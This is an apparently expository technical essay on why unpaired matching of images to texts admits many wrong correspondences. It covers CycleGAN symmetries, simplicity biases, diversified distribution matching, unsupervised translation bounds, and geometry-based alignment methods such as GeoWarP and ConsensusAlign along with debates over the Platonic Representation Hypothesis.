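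Let $p_X$ be the distribution of the images and $p_Y$ the distribution of the texts. A map $g$ from images to texts matches the distributions if $g(x)$ has distribution $p_Y$ whenever $x$ has distribution $p_X$. A measure-preserving automorphism is a reversible map $m$ from images to images that rearranges individual images but preserves their distribution, so $m(x)$ also has distribution $p_X$. If we apply $m$ first and then $g$, the input to $g$ still has distribution $p_X$, so the output still has distribution $p_Y$. The combined map $g \circ m$ therefore matches the texts exactly as well as $g$ does, although it describes every image $x$ as if it were the image $m(x)$.

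The standard example is the bell curve, which Shrestha and Fu (2024) use in *Towards Identifiable Unsupervised Domain Translation*. If $x$ is normally distributed with mean $\mu$, then the reflection $m(x) = 2\mu - x$ is a measure-preserving automorphism, meaning that it leaves the distribution unchanged. This is because the density depends only on the squared distance from the mean, and $(2\mu - x - \mu)^2 = (x-\mu)^2$. Suppose the heights of dogs in photos follow a bell curve around 50 cm, and the heights stated in texts have the same distribution. The correct map describes a 35 cm dog as 35 cm tall, while the reflected map describes it as 65 cm tall. Both maps produce the same bell curve of stated heights, but the reflected map is correct only for dogs exactly 50 cm tall.

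A lopsided distribution has the same problem as the symmetric bell curve. Swapping the dog at the 10th percentile of height with the dog at the 90th, the 20th with the 80th, and so on, again leaves the distribution unchanged. Shrestha and Fu prove that a continuous distribution has a map that moves points but preserves the distribution, as long as its density is positive throughout a connected region with no holes through it.

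The wrong matchings are easy to count when the classes are separate. Suppose a third of the photos show dogs, a third show cats and a third show rivers, and each text is one of three equally frequent words.

| Dogs get | Cats get | Rivers get | Photos described correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog | cat | river | All |
| dog | river | cat | One third |
| river | cat | dog | One third |
| cat | dog | river | One third |
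| cat | river | dog | None |
| river | dog | cat | None |

All six match the texts perfectly. A system that ends up with one of them at random will describe a third of the photos correctly on average, the same as if it assigned words blindly.

Unequal frequencies rule out some wrong matchings. If half of the photos show dogs and half of the texts are "dog", while cats and rivers have a quarter each, "dog" can only go with dogs, which leaves two possible matchings. With shares of 50%, 30% and 20%, only the correct matching remains. Frequencies help less with a real vocabulary, where many words are about equally common and samples are finite. In 1,000 photos, the observed share of a subject with a true share of 30% is typically off by about 1.4 percentage points, so nobody could reliably tell it from one with a share of 29%.

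Co-occurrence can help match images to words when frequencies don't. Suppose dogs, cats and rivers are equally common, but dogs and rivers appear together in 10% of photos, dogs and cats in 5%, and cats and rivers in 1%. If the words occur together at the same rates, only the correct matching fits. But if cats appeared equally often with dogs and with rivers, a matching that swapped dogs and rivers would fit too. Even a system that gets every class right can still reverse the dogs' heights, calling tall dogs short and short dogs tall.

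### Why translating back does not help

Zhu, Park and colleagues tried to reduce the ambiguity by adding a second map, $f$, which translates back. Training penalises the difference between an image $x$ and its reconstruction $f(g(x))$, and likewise in the other direction. They call this cycle consistency.

It does rule out some bad maps. If a system flips a coin to decide between "dog" and "cat" for every photo of either animal, it matches the word frequencies, but the return trip will produce the wrong animal half of the time. Cycle consistency doesn't rule out a consistent exchange, however. A system that calls every dog "river" and draws a dog whenever it receives "river" passes the test perfectly, and so do all six matchings in the table. In symbols, replace $g$ by $g \circ m$ and $f$ by $m^{-1} \circ f$. If the original pair was cycle-consistent, the round trip is now

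$$m^{-1}(f(g(m(x)))) = m^{-1}(m(x)) = x$$

In *Kernel of CycleGAN as a Principle Homogeneous Space*, Moriakov, Adler and Teuwen (2020) prove that composing a perfect solution with any measure-preserving automorphism gives another perfect solution. They also prove that any two perfect solutions differ by exactly one such automorphism. So if a perfect solution exists, there are as many perfect solutions as automorphisms.

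The same reasoning applies to LQAE, because its reconstruction loss is the half of cycle consistency that goes from picture to text and back to picture. Zhu, Park and colleagues similarly describe CycleGAN as two autoencoders trained together, each of which encodes an image by translating it into one that resembles the other collection.

Even exact cycle consistency can leave more than one optimal map. Grover, Chute and colleagues (2020) showed this with *AlignFlow*, a system built from exactly reversible networks, so translating an image and then translating it back always returns the original. AlignFlow connects the two kinds of images through a shared list of hidden numbers. If those numbers follow a symmetric distribution and the networks are flexible enough, swapping some of the numbers gives a different translation with the same score. The proof covers only one of AlignFlow's training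 methods, and the other methods worked much better in practice.

### Digits that change identity

Moriakov and colleagues tested whether neural networks actually learn such symmetries by training CycleGAN to translate a collection of handwritten digits into itself. The obvious solution is to leave every digit unchanged. But when they classified the outputs with a separate network, they found that CycleGAN had learned something close to a fixed permutation of the digits, in which, for example, 2 became 6 and 6 became 2. They suggest that CycleGAN had separated the identity of a digit from its handwriting. If so, any of the 3,628,800 permutations of the ten digits is a possible symmetry, at least if the digits are about equally frequent.

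The translating network in this experiment had no shortcut connections that could pass details of the input straight to the output. A network with such shortcuts would probably learn more easily to leave the digits unchanged. Moriakov and colleagues suspect that the network's design, not CycleGAN's loss, usually keeps permutations from appearing.

They also trained CycleGAN to translate between two types of MRI brain scan. A head is roughly symmetric, so a mirrored scan looks about as realistic as the original, but it could show a tumour in the wrong half of the brain. Mirroring the system's outputs raised the loss fairly little, from 0.83 to 1.01. But it reduced their similarity to the true scan, measured as a signal-to-noise ratio, from 23.8 to 15.4 decibels, which corresponds to about seven times the squared error.

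Adding a penalty for changing the input, known as an identity loss, made the mirrored scans much easier to detect, with a loss of 2.31 against 0.46. The penalty makes sense for two scans of the same head, which should largely agree point by point, but a photo and a sentence have no points in common. LQAE can measure distances between image and word embeddings, but its encoder can map images of dogs to any region of the word embeddings, so a small distance doesn't show that a word describes the image. Even for images, Moriakov and colleagues advise against using CycleGAN in critical tasks such as medical imaging when the two kinds of image differ substantially.

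Shrestha and Fu's results show that a system can match a whole collection of images well without translating each image correctly. They had several systems translate upright handwritten digits into digits rotated by 90 degrees, and back. U-GAT-IT had the best FID scores in both directions (11.7 and 11.8), which means its outputs as a whole were the closest to real digits. But its average distance from the correct translation was 0.25, on a scale of perceived difference where lower is better. Shrestha and Fu's own method had worse FID scores (16.1 and 14.0) but distances of only 0.11 and 0.09. In their examples, the other systems sometimes turn a digit into a different rotated digit. A later paper by Shrestha, Timilsina and colleagues, *Domain Transfer Becomes Identifiable via a Single Alignment* (2026), shows a 7 that several systems turn into a different digit.

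Digits can also change when they come from photos. Grover and colleagues show examples in which CyCADA, an earlier cycle-consistent system, turned photographed house numbers into the wrong handwritten digits. These examples were selected and are not typical. A classifier trained with CyCADA's help recognised 90.4% of handwritten digits correctly, compared with 67.1% for one trained only on the house numbers. That improvement would hardly be possible if CyCADA had turned most digits into different ones. But CyCADA also used the labels of the house numbers to keep translations consistent, so its success is weak evidence of what can be done with unlabelled data.

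### When the proportions differ

In the cases so far, the correct map has always been one of the perfect solutions, and the problem was to find it. If the image and text collections have different proportions, the correct map is no longer a perfect solution.

Take 1,000 photos, 500 of dogs and 500 of cats, and a collection of texts in which 80% say "dog" and 20% say "cat". To match the texts exactly, a system must write "dog" for 800 photos. Only 500 photos show dogs, so at least 300 cats become "dogs", and at least 30% of the descriptions are wrong. That is the best case. If the system also writes "cat" for 200 of the dogs, 70% are wrong, and the match is still perfect. In general, if class $i$ makes up a share $p_i$ of the images and the text that is true of it makes up a share $q_i$ of the texts, exact matching mislabels at least

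$$\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i |p_i - q_i|$$

of the images, which here is ½(0.3 + 0.3) = 0.3.

More data and better training make this problem worse, because they bring the system closer to an exact match. A system that described every photo correctly would produce "dog" only half of the time, and a good discriminator would detect the mismatch.

Most image and text collections probably differ in how often they include each thing. Zhu, Park and colleagues could collect zebra photos to go with their horse photos, but writers don't match how often they mention dogs to how often dogs appear in ImageNet. People also tend to write about what is unusual or important in a scene, and seldom mention background details such as grass.

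LQAE's language loss instead rewards probable strings without requiring any particular frequencies, so it doesn't force 30% of the descriptions to be wrong, but it can favour the wrong correspondence. Suppose that 60% of the photos show cats and 40% show dogs, and that the language model gives "dog" a probability of 0.8 and "cat" a probability of 0.2. The true code has an average loss of 0.4 × 0.22 + 0.6 × 1.61 ≈ 1.05. Swapping the two words lowers the loss to 0.6 × 0.22 + 0.4 × 1.61 ≈ 0.78, because the more probable word is now used for the more common animal. Reconstruction is equally good with both codes.

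### Preferring simple maps

Unpaired translation still works surprisingly often. CycleGAN usually turns a horse into a zebra in the same pose, although a zebra in another pose would also pass the discriminator. Galanti, Wolf and Benaim (2017) try to explain this in *The Role of Minimal Complexity Functions in Unsupervised Learning of Semantic Mappings*. They ask why a similar system, DiscoGAN, matches striped handbags with striped shoes rather than checked ones. They hypothesize that the correct map is usually the simplest one that matches the distributions, and that researchers choose networks just large enough to learn it. Cycle consistency can't be the reason, since a consistent swap of stripes and checks survives the round trip. Matching frequencies are an unlikely reason too, since stripes probably aren't equally common on bags and shoes.

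They illustrate this with two parallel line segments of the same length, each uniformly covered with points. Infinitely many maps from one segment to the other preserve the distribution, including ones that cut the segment into pieces and rearrange them. A network with only two hidden neurons can represent just two of these maps, one that sends each point straight across and one that reverses the order, sending $x$ to $1-x$. Requiring a simple map therefore rules out nearly all the wrong ones but not the reversal, which is the same kind of symmetry that turned short dogs into tall ones in the earlier example.

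Galanti and colleagues measured a map's complexity by the number of layers a network needs to represent it, and tested their hypothesis on photos of faces. In one test, they used DiscoGAN with networks of different depths to turn photos of men into photos of women. They measured how far the outputs were from real photos of women, and used a face recognition network to measure how much each face resembled the original.

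| Layers | Distance from real photos of women (lower is better) | Similarity to the original face |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.527 | 0.301 |
| 6 | 0.203 | 0.269 |
| 8 | 0.091 | 0.103 |
| 12 | 0.083 | 0.089 |

With four layers, the network failed to produce images of women. With six, it did so reasonably well and kept much of the original face. With eight or more, the outputs looked more realistic as a group but resembled their originals much less. One would expect this if larger networks can represent more of the wrong maps. Galanti and colleagues also showed that small networks can often work without cycle consistency, though not for turning handbags into shoes.

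They also searched for symmetries directly, by training networks of 2 to 12 layers to map a collection of images to itself while rewarding them for changing the images. The only measure-preserving maps they found left the images essentially unchanged. This seems to contradict Moriakov and colleagues' digit permutations, but the results probably differ because digits fall into ten separate classes of similar size, which are easy to swap, whereas faces vary continuously and in many ways at once. If so, words are more like digits than faces in this respect.

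Their mathematical result is weaker than the hypothesis. It bounds the number of simplest maps by the number of fairly simple symmetries of the data, a number they expect to be small but can't calculate. They also assume that a network's function essentially determines its weights, which they could prove for their type of network only with one hidden layer.

The bigger doubt for image codes is whether the correct map from images to words is simple. A system that turns a picture of a man into a picture of a woman can use a simple map because it can leave most of the picture unchanged. It can't do that when it turns a picture of a dog into the word "dog". The word's embedding comes from how people use the word in text, and mapping dog pictures to it is not obviously simpler than mapping them to "Nicholson". It would be simpler if the words were arranged relative to one another in much the same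 way as the images, because one smooth map could then match all the images to the right words.

### Matching many groups at once

Shrestha and Fu propose a different remedy, diversified distribution matching, in which a single map has to match several groups within the two collections, not just the collections as wholes. Suppose the heights of brown dogs are distributed symmetrically around 40 cm and those of black dogs around 60 cm, and the texts mention colour. Reflecting all heights around 40 cm preserves the distribution for the brown dogs but moves the black dogs to around 20 cm, which doesn't match the texts about them. Reflecting around 60 cm fails for the brown dogs, and no other reflection works for both groups.

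In the example with three classes, a label for "animal" would fix the word "river" but still allow dogs and cats to trade places. Another label, such as "barks", would settle those as well. Shrestha and Fu's theorem has a similar condition. For any two separate regions of image space, at least one group must contain different shares of its images in the two regions. If the chance that a given pair of groups fails this condition is at most $\rho$, then with $I$ groups the system finds the correct map with a probability of at least

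$$1-\rho^{\,I(I-1)/2}$$

With $\rho = 0.5$, the formula guarantees only 50% for two groups, but 98% for four groups, which form six pairs. But it multiplies the chances of failure as if the pairs were independent, and pairs that share a group may well fail together.

This method also eases the problem of unequal proportions. If the system matches dog photos only with dog texts, dogs can make up a larger share of the texts than of the photos. Only the proportions within each group have to agree, such as the shares of brown and black dogs.

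But diversified matching needs a label for every image and every text, as Shrestha and colleagues acknowledge in their 2026 paper. In the digit experiment, the labels were the digits themselves, so the method could not turn a 7 into a 4 without violating its training objective. The low error therefore shows that the method found the right version within each digit, not that it could identify the digits without labels. For faces, Shrestha and Fu got labels such as "black hair" from CLIP, and so indirectly from captions. Applying the method to a text-like code would require someone to label the photos of dogs as dogs, which is much of what we would want to learn from a readable code.

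The theory also assumes that images and texts correspond one to one. Shrestha and Fu list this as a limitation even for translation between images, and it is more serious for descriptions, because many sentences are true of a photo of a brown dog and each is true of many other photos.

*Diversified Flow Matching with Translation Identifiability* (Shrestha and Fu, 2025) extends the approach to a more stable kind of image generator. The 2026 paper shows that a single correct pair can be enough labelling if each part of the input affects only certain parts of the output.

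### Translating a rich language without pairs

The most optimistic reply comes from *A Theory of Unsupervised Translation Motivated by Understanding Animal Communication*, in which Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2022) ask whether whale communication could be translated into English without any translated examples. They assume access to a language model that estimates how plausible an English text is, and choose the translator that makes all the translations together as plausible as possible. This approach doesn't require the source to resemble English or whales to talk about the same things as people.

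Their small example uses three Welsh sentences, "bwytaodd siarc siarc", "bwytaodd eog bennog" and "bwytaodd siarc eog", and four English ones that say which sea animals eat which. "Bwytaodd" occurs in every Welsh sentence and "eat" in every English one, so the two should match. Only "siarc" occurs twice in one sentence, and only sharks eat their own kind in the English sentences, so "siarc" should mean "shark". "Eog" occurs with "siarc", so it should mean "salmon", which sharks eat, and "bennog" must then mean "herring", which salmon eat. The words can be matched without a dictionary because the pattern of who eats whom fits in only one way.

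This is co-occurrence on a larger scale, and it partly answers the objection about fluent but false codes. Dogs on grass and fish in water could trade places because the code contained only two facts. If it also recorded that dogs chase cats and that fish swim under boats, the swapped code would have fish chasing cats, and the language model would give it a low probability. Keeping one false translation consistent requires more and more others, until the text becomes implausible. In a similar example from Goldwasser and colleagues, a translator wrongly renders "reef" as "ocean basin". The first paragraph of the translation is about as plausible as the correct one, but the next mentions sea turtles, and the language model GPT-3 gave the whole wrong text a probability about 10,000 times lower than the correct text.

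They prove two error bounds for simplified languages. In one, a language consists of statements about pairs of things, like the sentences about sharks and salmon. The share of wrong translations is then at most of the order of

$$\frac{1}{\alpha}\left(\frac{\ln n}{\alpha d}+\sqrt{\frac{r\ln n}{m}}\right)$$

where $n$ is the number of things that English has words for, $r$ the number in the source language, $d$ the average number of facts about each thing, $m$ the number of source sentences, and $\alpha$ the agreement between the two languages about the facts, from 0 for none to 1 for complete agreement. More sentences shrink only the second term in the brackets. The first stays the same even with unlimited data, because some groups of facts look alike and can trade places. It shrinks when there are more facts about each thing, so richer languages are easier to translate. If the agreement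 $\alpha$ halves, it takes four times as many facts per thing to make up for it.

The other bound doesn't require any structure in the language. It assumes that a share $\alpha$ of all possible texts is nonsense that neither language contains, so a translator that produces such nonsense must be wrong. The error is then at most of the order of $\ln|\Theta| / (\alpha \min(m, |T|))$, where $|\Theta|$ is the number of translators under consideration and $|T|$ the number of different texts in the source language. For this bound to be small, the translator has to be simple compared with the language, which an image encoder is not. For an encoder specified by a million 16-bit numbers, with $\alpha = 0.1$, the full version of the theorem requires more than six billion samples to guarantee an error below 10%, while ImageNet has about 1.3 million photos. Neural networks often do much better than such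 worst-case bounds, so the approach could still work, but the theorem is no evidence that it would.

Some other assumptions also fit image codes poorly. The correct translator must be among the candidates and translate different texts differently. In the model with facts, a translator must also use one word consistently for one thing. LQAE's encoder can use different words for a dog's ear depending on the background, so it can adjust its other words to compensate for a mistake. The bounds also don't account for the time needed to find the best translator. Goldwasser and colleagues tested them only on artificial data (for example, with 9 things in the source language and 10 in the target) and describe the theory as a first step.

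Still, their work identifies conditions under which the text itself could push a code towards true descriptions: many facts about each thing, a translator with little freedom, and a language model that strongly influences the code. LQAE has little of any of these, and its codes contain no sentences that state facts.

Goldwasser and colleagues also ask how anyone would know whether a translation learned without paired examples had succeeded. Millions of fluent, consistent translations would be a good sign, but the training already optimises for plausibility. They imagine two beings who talk through a faulty translator and both find the conversation natural. With an image code, people can at least compare the words with the picture, but each comparison supplies the kind of paired information that LQAE's training leaves out.

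## How much can be matched from geometry alone, without pairs

Matching the overall statistics of images and texts still allows many wrong correspondences, but a method can also compare how the two collections are arranged. In an image model's embeddings, photos of dogs lie near photos of cats and far from photos of rivers, and sentences about these subjects are arranged similarly in a language model's embeddings. If the two arrangements have the same shape, rotating one to fit the other should bring each photo close to sentences that are true of it, without any labelled pairs.

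The best-known version of this idea is the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024. They hypothesized that as neural networks grow and learn from more data, their embeddings converge on a shared arrangement, even if one network has only processed pictures and another only text.

In the earlier example, dogs, cats and rivers were equally common, so six matchings fitted the word frequencies equally well. Similarity can help choose among them. Suppose, using invented numbers, the image model gives dogs and cats a similarity of 0.8, dogs and rivers 0.3, and cats and rivers 0.1, while the language model gives the corresponding words 0.7, 0.4 and 0.1. We can score a matching by multiplying the similarity of each pair of image classes by the similarity of the words assigned to them, then adding the three products.

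| Dogs get | Cats get | Rivers get | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog | cat | river | 0.69 |
| cat | dog | river | 0.63 |
| dog | river | cat | 0.54 |
| river | dog | cat | 0.42 |
| cat | river | dog | 0.33 |
| river | cat | dog | 0.27 |

The correct matching scores highest, but swapping dogs and cats lowers the score by only 0.06, while swapping dogs and rivers lowers it by 0.42. A little noise in the similarities could make the dog-cat swap score highest. If dogs and cats were equally similar to rivers, that swap would tie with the correct matching. Methods of this kind should therefore get broad categories right more often than details, and the results below mostly fit that expectation.

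### How GeoWarP finds a rotation

In *Shared Geometry as a Rosetta Stone*, Schnaus, Dagès and colleagues (2026) turned this idea into a method called GeoWarP. GeoWarP takes image embeddings from one model and text embeddings from another, without changing either model, and looks for a rotation, possibly combined with a reflection, that aligns the image embeddings with the text embeddings.

A rotation preserves all distances and angles, which leaves little room for a match that fits well but is wrong. A rotation between two 768-dimensional spaces has about 295,000 adjustable numbers, far fewer than a typical image encoder. Goldwasser and colleagues' theory of translation without pairs also favours translators with little freedom.

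GeoWarP tries to solve

$$\min_{W,\,T}\ \sum_i\sum_j T_{ij}\,\|W x_i-y_j\|^2$$

where $x_i$ is the embedding of image $i$, $y_j$ the embedding of text $j$, $W$ the rotation, and $T_{ij}$ the weight with which the method matches image $i$ to text $j$. Either half of the problem is easy once the other is solved. Given the matches, a formula yields the best rotation directly. Given the rotation, a standard algorithm finds the one-to-one matches with the smallest total distance. GeoWarP alternates between the two, but this only works from a good starting point. A wrong rotation produces wrong matches, which produce another wrong rotation, and Schnaus and colleagues report that random starting points give the method almost nothing to work with.

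GeoWarP therefore starts from groups of similar items:

1. It draws 10,000 images and 10,000 texts at random, and sorts each set into 30 clusters of similar embeddings.
2. It pairs the 30 image clusters with the 30 text clusters so that their similarities agree as well as possible, much as in the table above.
3. It repeats these two steps 30 times with new draws and averages the results.
4. It uses the average to match individual images to individual texts, and computes a first rotation from these matches.
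5. It alternates between matching and rotating 100 times, with new draws of 10,000 each time.

There are about $2.7 \times 10^{32}$ ways to pair 30 clusters with 30 others, so step 2 needs a specialised search program. According to Schnaus and colleagues, the quality of this search matters more than any other choice in the algorithm. The search maximises centered kernel alignment (CKA), which compares two tables of similarities between the same items. CKA is 1 if the tables are proportional after centring and close to 0 if they are unrelated.

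The researchers gave GeoWarP the images from one half of a captioned collection and the captions from the other half, so at best it could match a photo to the caption of a similar photo. One-to-one matching also forces some wrong matches if the photos and texts cover their subjects in different proportions. However, GeoWarP discards the matches at the end and keeps only the rotation. A rotation can't fit each wrong match separately, so it may still be roughly right.

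### What GeoWarP achieves without pairs

Researchers still need pairs to evaluate a rotation. For each image, they calculate the fraction of captions that are closer to it than its own caption is. The average over all images is called the FOSCTTM ("fraction of samples closer than the true match"). It is 0 for perfect alignment and 0.5 for chance.

Schnaus and colleagues tested 21 combinations of seven image models and three text models on COCO, a collection of everyday photos with human captions. GeoWarP's average FOSCTTM was 0.154, so among 40,504 test images, the captions of about 6,200 other images ranked above the correct one on average. The better of two earlier methods without pairs averaged 0.223. CLIP, which learned from 400 million captioned images, scored 0.0006, or about 24 images. GeoWarP does far better than chance but is much too imprecise to find an image's own caption.

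Some combinations worked much better than others. With DINOv2, an image model that learned without captions, and the language model Qwen3-8B, a single round of clustering gave a FOSCTTM of 0.148. Averaging 30 rounds lowered it to 0.076, and the alternating steps then lowered it to 0.020.

The researchers also classified pictures by rotating each picture's embedding into the text space and choosing the category whose description was closest. Averaged over the 21 combinations, this was right for 47.4% of pictures in CIFAR-10, which has ten categories. The correct category was among the top five for 30.1% of pictures in CIFAR-100 and 26.5% in ImageNet-100, compared with 5% by chance. The combination of DINOv2 and Qwen3-8B reached 79.6% on CIFAR-10.

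To check whether GeoWarP relied on some hidden trace of the original pairs, Schnaus and colleagues combined COCO's images with captions from a different dataset. The average FOSCTTM rose to 0.236, but most combinations did about as well as before. The increase came mainly from one way of computing text embeddings that works badly for long captions.

In both experiments, though, all the texts described photos. The researchers point out that much text on the web doesn't describe anything visible and may share less structure with images. LQAE's language model learned from general text, so we can't infer much from these results about whether its vocabulary could be aligned in the same way.

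GeoWarP works best when the two models' embeddings already have similar geometry. Across model pairs from seven scientific fields, including medicine, CKA, which measures this similarity, accounted for 69% of the variation in matching error (FOSCTTM). But computing CKA between images and texts requires knowing which text belongs to which image, so someone with no pairs can't use it to predict whether GeoWarP will succeed.

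### Combining many models

Yin, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *From Pairwise to Collective*, ran GeoWarP on 21 combinations of image and text models with five random seeds each. They counted runs with a FOSCTTM above 0.05 as failures, and 68 of the 105 runs failed. Picking the best of four shorter attempts by GeoWarP's own objective still left 65 failures.

The ConsensusAlign method uses information that GeoWarP ignores. When several image models process the same images, we know which of their embeddings belong together, and the same is true of text models and texts. ConsensusAlign joins the embeddings that seven image models give a photo into one long list, and compresses it to the 768 directions that capture the most variation. It does the same with three text models, then runs GeoWarP's procedure once, between the pooled image embeddings and the pooled text embeddings. Finally, it uses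 the known correspondences within each pool to connect each model to its pool, so a user only has to run one image model and one text model.

| Method | Average FOSCTTM | Failed runs | Accuracy on ten image datasets | Correct caption ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GeoWarP | 0.1457 | 68 of 105 | 10.9% | 6.2% |
| ConsensusAlign | 0.0099 | 0 of 105 | 19.6% | 22.0% |
| Rotation from 41,391 true pairs | 0.0036 | 0 of 105 | 24.7% | 36.0% |

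The last column is for 1,000 photos and 5,000 captions from Flickr30k. ConsensusAlign gets much closer to the rotation from true pairs than GeoWarP does, and even its worst run had a FOSCTTM of 0.0256.

Pooling probably helps because every model has quirks, which partly cancel when models are combined. The CKA between the pooled images and texts was 0.73, compared with 0.48 to 0.68 for individual pairs of models. But two versions of MAE, an image model trained to fill in hidden parts of pictures, could make a larger pool fail until Yin and colleagues gave less weight to models that didn't match the rest.

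The method also seems to need a lot of data. On two smaller caption collections, fitting from scratch failed almost as badly with pooling as without it (FOSCTTM 0.36 and 0.31). Reusing the rotation learned on COCO brought FOSCTTM down to about 0.015.

### When the shapes provably match

In *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs*, Balestriero and LeCun (2026) identify conditions under which separately trained models must arrive at the same arrangement. Their Platonic Representation Theorem is about joint-embedding predictive architectures (JEPAs), which learn from pairs of inputs that count as views of the same thing, such as two photos of a scene or two captions of it. One term in the training loss pulls the embeddings of the two views together, and a second keeps all the embeddings from collapsing into a single point.

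The theorem assumes a world with a finite number of states. Each modality, such as images or text, turns a state $z$ into an observation $g_m(z)$, and different states always produce different observations. The training pairs connect the same states with the same probabilities in every modality. Finally, the best encoder for these pairs has to be unique except for rotations. Under these conditions, every optimal encoder $f_m$ satisfies

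$$f_m(g_m(z)) = Q_m\,h(z)$$

where $h$ is a single embedding of the world that all the modalities share and $Q_m$ is a rotation. The proof is short. Because an observation loses no information about the state, each encoder's training problem can be rewritten as a problem about the states themselves, and the rewritten problem is the same for every modality.

The condition that observations lose no information is very strong, because one caption can be true of many photos. Balestriero and LeCun acknowledge this, and that none of their experiments meets all the conditions exactly. They prove the uniqueness condition only for a simpler kind of JEPA than the one they train.

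They also bound the mismatch that results if the pairs differ between modalities. For the simpler kind of JEPA, the typical distance between the two embeddings after the best rotation is at most

$$\frac{2\sqrt{2}}{\delta}\,\|K_1-K_2\|_F$$

where $K_1$ and $K_2$ record which states the training pairs connect in each modality. The number $\delta$ measures how clearly the last direction that the embedding includes stands out from the first one it leaves out. If those two are nearly tied, $\delta$ is small and the bound permits a large mismatch. A related argument suggests that the most prominent directions are the best protected, which would explain why broad categories align more easily than details.

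The theorem guarantees that a suitable rotation exists, but not that anyone can find it without pairs. According to Balestriero and LeCun, the rotation can't be found from the averages and correlations within each collection, so a method like GeoWarP has to rely on finer structure, such as clusters.

The theory implies that text encoders should be trained on different descriptions of the same scene. Two parts of one caption share the writer's wording as well as the scene, and an encoder may use part of its embedding to represent that wording. Balestriero and LeCun argue that ordinary language models have a similar problem because they learn to continue a single document. To test this, the researchers trained small text encoders on texts describing 940 million web images, then aligned them with DINOv2 without pairs, using GeoWarP unchanged.

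| Text encoder | FOSCTTM | ImageNet-100, correct category in the top five |
|---|---|---|
| JEPA, different texts about one image | 0.018 | 64.4% |
| JEPA, two versions of one text | 0.026 | 46.7% |
| Next-word prediction on the same texts | 0.287 | 20.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.018 | 47.6% |
| CLIP's text encoder | 0.006 | 68.7% |

The JEPA in the first row has about a seventieth of Qwen3-8B's parameters and nearly matches CLIP's text encoder on classification. It has the same FOSCTTM as Qwen3-8B but is almost 17 points more accurate, so a good average rank doesn't guarantee that the closest text is the right one.

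This result is impressive, but "no pairs" describes only the final alignment step. Training on different texts about one image requires knowing which texts go with that image. In addition, a captioning program trained on captioned images wrote two of the three texts for each web image. In a smaller experiment, Balestriero and LeCun replaced these captions with computer-generated paraphrases of the original web-page texts, and the encoder's agreement with DINOv2 on a standard test fell from 0.107 to 0.060. The comparison between the first two rows is still fair, because both encoders learned from the same texts, but the 64.4% does not measure what a system could do with no paired information at any stage.

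### Do the models agree coarsely or locally?

Two groups of critics accept that image and text models have something in common but disagree about what it is. Both count shared neighbours. For a captioned image, they find the ten most similar images according to the image model and the ten most similar captions according to the language model, then count how many of those images have their own caption among the ten.

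*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows that size alone can inflate CKA. For unrelated embeddings with $d$ numbers each and $n$ samples, the expected score grows roughly in proportion to $d/n$, so larger models look more alike. Researchers also often report the best score among all pairs of layers, which favours models with many layers. Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions many times to see which scores arise by chance, then rescaled the real scores to account for this.

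After this correction, the correlation between a language model's ability and its CKA with image models dropped from 0.86 to 0.45. The correlation with shared neighbours stayed near 0.85. Gröger and colleagues conclude that models converge on which items are close to each other, but not on the overall shape of their representations.

GeoWarP has to fit all the embeddings with a single rotation, so it should fail if there were no shared overall shape. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) reach almost the opposite conclusion. They point out that the usual test uses ten neighbours out of 1,024 items, or about 1% of the collection. In a collection that small, an item's nearest neighbours may be only vaguely similar to it.

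Enlarging the collection to 15 million items reduced the share of neighbours common to images and text from 13.5% to 0.8%. After a similar enlargement, pairs of image models and pairs of language models still shared between 35% and 62% of their neighbours. The agreement between images and text remained stable only if the neighbourhood grew with the collection, staying at 1% of its size. At 15 million items, such a neighbourhood contains 150,000 items, too many for the agreement to be considered local.

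Koepke and colleagues also compared image and language models on ImageNet photos with captions of about 500 words. Measured by CKA, which mostly reflects the broadest differences between items, the similarity between an image model and a language model was 83–92% of the similarity between two image models. It was only 51–58% on a stricter measure that compares the complete ordering of distances.

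Some of this conflict is about terminology, because Gröger and colleagues use "local" for the neighbourhoods that Koepke and colleagues call "coarse". The two groups also ask different questions about CKA. Gröger and colleagues mainly test whether it rises as language models improve, but it could be fairly high throughout without rising.

GeoWarP's results favour the coarse reading. Unrelated embeddings have an expected FOSCTTM of 0.5 whatever the size of the models, so size can't explain a score of 0.154. The method reaches that score by matching 30 broad clusters and applying one rotation to all the embeddings, which would hardly work without a shared overall layout. Schnaus and colleagues' own measurements also show that clusters agree more consistently than small neighbourhoods.

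Caption quality also affects the measurements. Koepke and colleagues found that agreement with images has levelled off for recent language models. Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, found that it still rises if the captions are clean and informative. The correlation between a language model's score on a general knowledge test and its share of common neighbours was 0.46 on short, noisy captions from Wikipedia and 0.66 on careful human descriptions. It was still 0.59 after a language model had shortened the human descriptions to a tenth of their length.

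Even with good captions, image and text models shared just over 30% of their neighbours, compared with about 50% for two models of the same kind. Herbst and colleagues also found that about 100 dimensions were enough to capture the agreement, although the language models they tested had between 1,536 and 5,120.

Using a single caption per scene can also make two models look less similar than they are, because a caption mentions some things and leaves out others. *Platonic Representations under Lossy Observations* (Kutlu, 2026) estimates the size of this effect from the differences between captions of the same scene. With only two captions per video clip, the method predicted the CKA for averages of 6, 12 and 18 captions to within 0.004.

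Part of the measured gap between images and text therefore comes from the captions rather than the models. But Kutlu's corrected score measures agreement with an average over all the captions people might write, while a reader gets only one sentence, which is missing whatever its author left out.

### Fluent sentences about other pictures

GeoWarP and ConsensusAlign work with one continuous embedding per image and one per text and never produce tokens, so they don't make a code like LQAE's readable. To get words, a user looks up the sentence whose embedding is closest to the image's rotated embedding. A person wrote that sentence, so it is always fluent and its words have their ordinary meanings, and the only possible error is that the system picks the wrong sentence.

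As with the river sentence, a reader can't detect such an error from the words alone. A photo of a black dog on a sofa might be described as "a cat asleep on a couch", which is plausible and mostly right, but someone who had only the sentence would think the photo showed a cat.

ConsensusAlign ranked one of the photo's own captions first for 22% of the Flickr30k photos. For the other 78%, the reader would get a caption written for a different photo. That caption could still be true of the photo, since "a man riding a wave" fits many photos, but neither Schnaus and colleagues nor Yin and colleagues report how often the retrieved captions are true. FOSCTTM doesn't measure this either, because it penalises a true caption from another photo just as much as a false one.

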